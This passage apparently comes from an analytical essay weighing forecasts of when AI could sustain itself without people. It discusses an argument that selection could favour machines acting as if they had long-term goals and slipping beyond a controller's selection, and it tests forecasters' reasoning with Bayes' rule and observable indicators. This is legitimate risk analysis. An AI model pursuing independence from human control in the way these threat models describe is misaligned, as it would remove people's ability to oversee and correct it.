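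Microsoft's underwater data centre illustrates the fourth step, because the dry nitrogen that suited its servers would suffocate a person. Chipmaking also uses toxic gases and furnaces hot enough to melt silicon. An economy without people would not need to keep such conditions indoors.

This argument would apply even to an AI without long-term goals, which AI Impacts sets aside as less worrying, because selection could favour machinery that acted as if it had such goals. But the second and third steps need variation that passes from one copy to the next. Computers can copy designs without errors, so a robot with a useful defect would not pass it on unless something recorded the change and built it into later robots. Such variation is more likely in programs that keep learning, and in the many small decisions about which equipment to repair or reorder.

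Even where variation exists, a controller can select against it. Farmers have kept maize dependent on them for thousands of years by choosing which seeds to sow, and large animals suppress most cancers for decades although their cells divide and mutate constantly. Landry and Ellen would reply that this control sometimes fails, and that over unlimited time one failure could be enough. But to show that control must eventually fail, they would need to show that the risk doesn't shrink fast enough as the controller improves. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that a friendly self-sufficient AI would stay friendly, but it doesn't show that such an AI couldn't.

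### How much the longevity record should count

The argument from longevity is that living lineages have lasted for millions of years and no machine has ever kept itself going without people. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far this should change a forecast. Call it a fast world if self-sufficient AI arrives within 20 years, and a slow world if it arrives later or never. The rule is

odds of a fast world after the evidence = odds before / r,

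where r is how many times more likely the evidence is in a slow world than in a fast one. Someone who starts with even odds and thinks the record is twice as likely in a slow world ends up with odds of 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent chance of a fast world. To get down to 10 per cent, r has to be nine.

| How many times likelier the record is in a slow world | Chance of a fast world, starting from 50% | Chance of a fast world, starting from 20% |
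|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |
| 9 | 10% | 3% |

A ratio of nine would be hard to justify. We would expect to see no self-sufficient machine today whether self-sufficient AI were ten years away (a fast world) or a century away (a slow one). The absence of such machines favours a slow world only if a fast one would probably have produced something visible by now, such as a robot workshop that ran for a year without help. Suppose the chance of having seen such a workshop by now is 50 per cent in a fast world and 5 per cent in a slow one. The chance of having seen none is then 50 per cent in a fast world and 95 per cent in a slow one, so the ratio, r, is 1.9. For r to reach nine, the chance of having seen one in a fast world would have to be about 89 per cent, which is too high given that hardly anyone has tried to build one.

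Evidence from living systems tells us even less than evidence from engineered ones. Oaks and bacteria show that self-maintenance is possible, but that is true whether or not AI could last without people. Survivorship bias also makes evolved lineages look more durable than they usually are.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Machines have never lasted without people because they can't repair themselves, make all their own parts or do without people's unwritten skills. Anyone who has studied robots and chip supply chains has already taken these facts into account. Suppose the evidence from robots is three times as likely in a slow world, and so is the evidence from supply chains, given what we know about robots. The combined ratio is nine, which lowers even odds to 10 per cent. Multiplying by another two for the longevity record would lower the estimate to about 5 per cent.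 But if the record only reflects the same weaknesses, its ratio after the other evidence is close to one, and the estimate should stay at about 10 per cent.

The more general lesson that physical projects run into unforeseen obstacles could still apply. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra describes this as one of the two simple rules of thumb behind many disagreements about AI. People who expect slow change point out that leading economies have grown by about 2 per cent a year for 100 to 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change argue that growth has sped up over the past 10,000 years, perhaps from 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC, as more people had more ideas and produced enough food for still more people. They think the same feedback could start again if AI and robots could make more AI and robots.

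Each camp also has a reason to doubt the other. The slow camp has heard predictions of a revolution before, and the fast camp has heard of many bottlenecks that only caused delays. This may be why forecasts of AI's peak effect on growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to more than 1,000 per cent a year, even among people who have discussed it at length. The fast camp's rule has the same weakness as the longevity record, because it assumes the disputed point that machines can carry out every step of making more machines.

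### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee can at least say what they would look for. Collier asked both of them what they could observe in the next two or three years that would show whether the ten-year forecast was on track:

| Observation | How they would respond |
|---|---|
| The number of humanoid robots takes off, even if they aren't very good | Lee would think he was wrong and expect self-sufficiency relatively soon |
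| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair faster than expected | Lee would move his forecast earlier |
| Robotics advances quickly, but factories make few humanoids | Lee would expect people to remain essential |
| General-purpose robot software stops improving | Cotra would move her forecast later for the robot route |
| Automation doesn't spread through chipmaking and power production | Cotra would think progress was slower than she had expected |

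Cotra also wants to know why robot hands are still poor. If a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. The problem would be harder if nobody could build one at any price. A graph of how hands improve from year to year would help distinguish the two cases.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what humanoid robots would show. Lee considers them the best early warning, because specialised machines usually still need a person to carry parts, unload trucks or fix breakdowns. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work. A fully automated chip factory without humanoids would impress Cotra more than Lee, unless it also repaired its own machines.

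The sign Lee described has begun to appear if judged by numbers alone, since shipments of humanoid robots are already more than double those of 2025. But few of these robots do practical work yet, and Lee's main doubts are about repair, so sales figures should change his forecast much less than a record of robots working for a year with only other robots to repair them. Patel reports a more modest prediction from Erdil, that by next year AI will be able to control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

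Measurements have already changed the debate about how much AI speeds up research. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, METR's best evidence was a trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, and in an investigation at Anthropic, METR has since found progress going at twice its earlier pace. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of how much AI speeds up mining, repairs or the building of chip factories.

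Cotra thinks that very capable AI might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines closer to bacteria, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Even a clear failure of robots would therefore not settle the question for her. None of the signs in the table would be much help in detecting this route, because the early work would take place in biology and chemistry laboratories.
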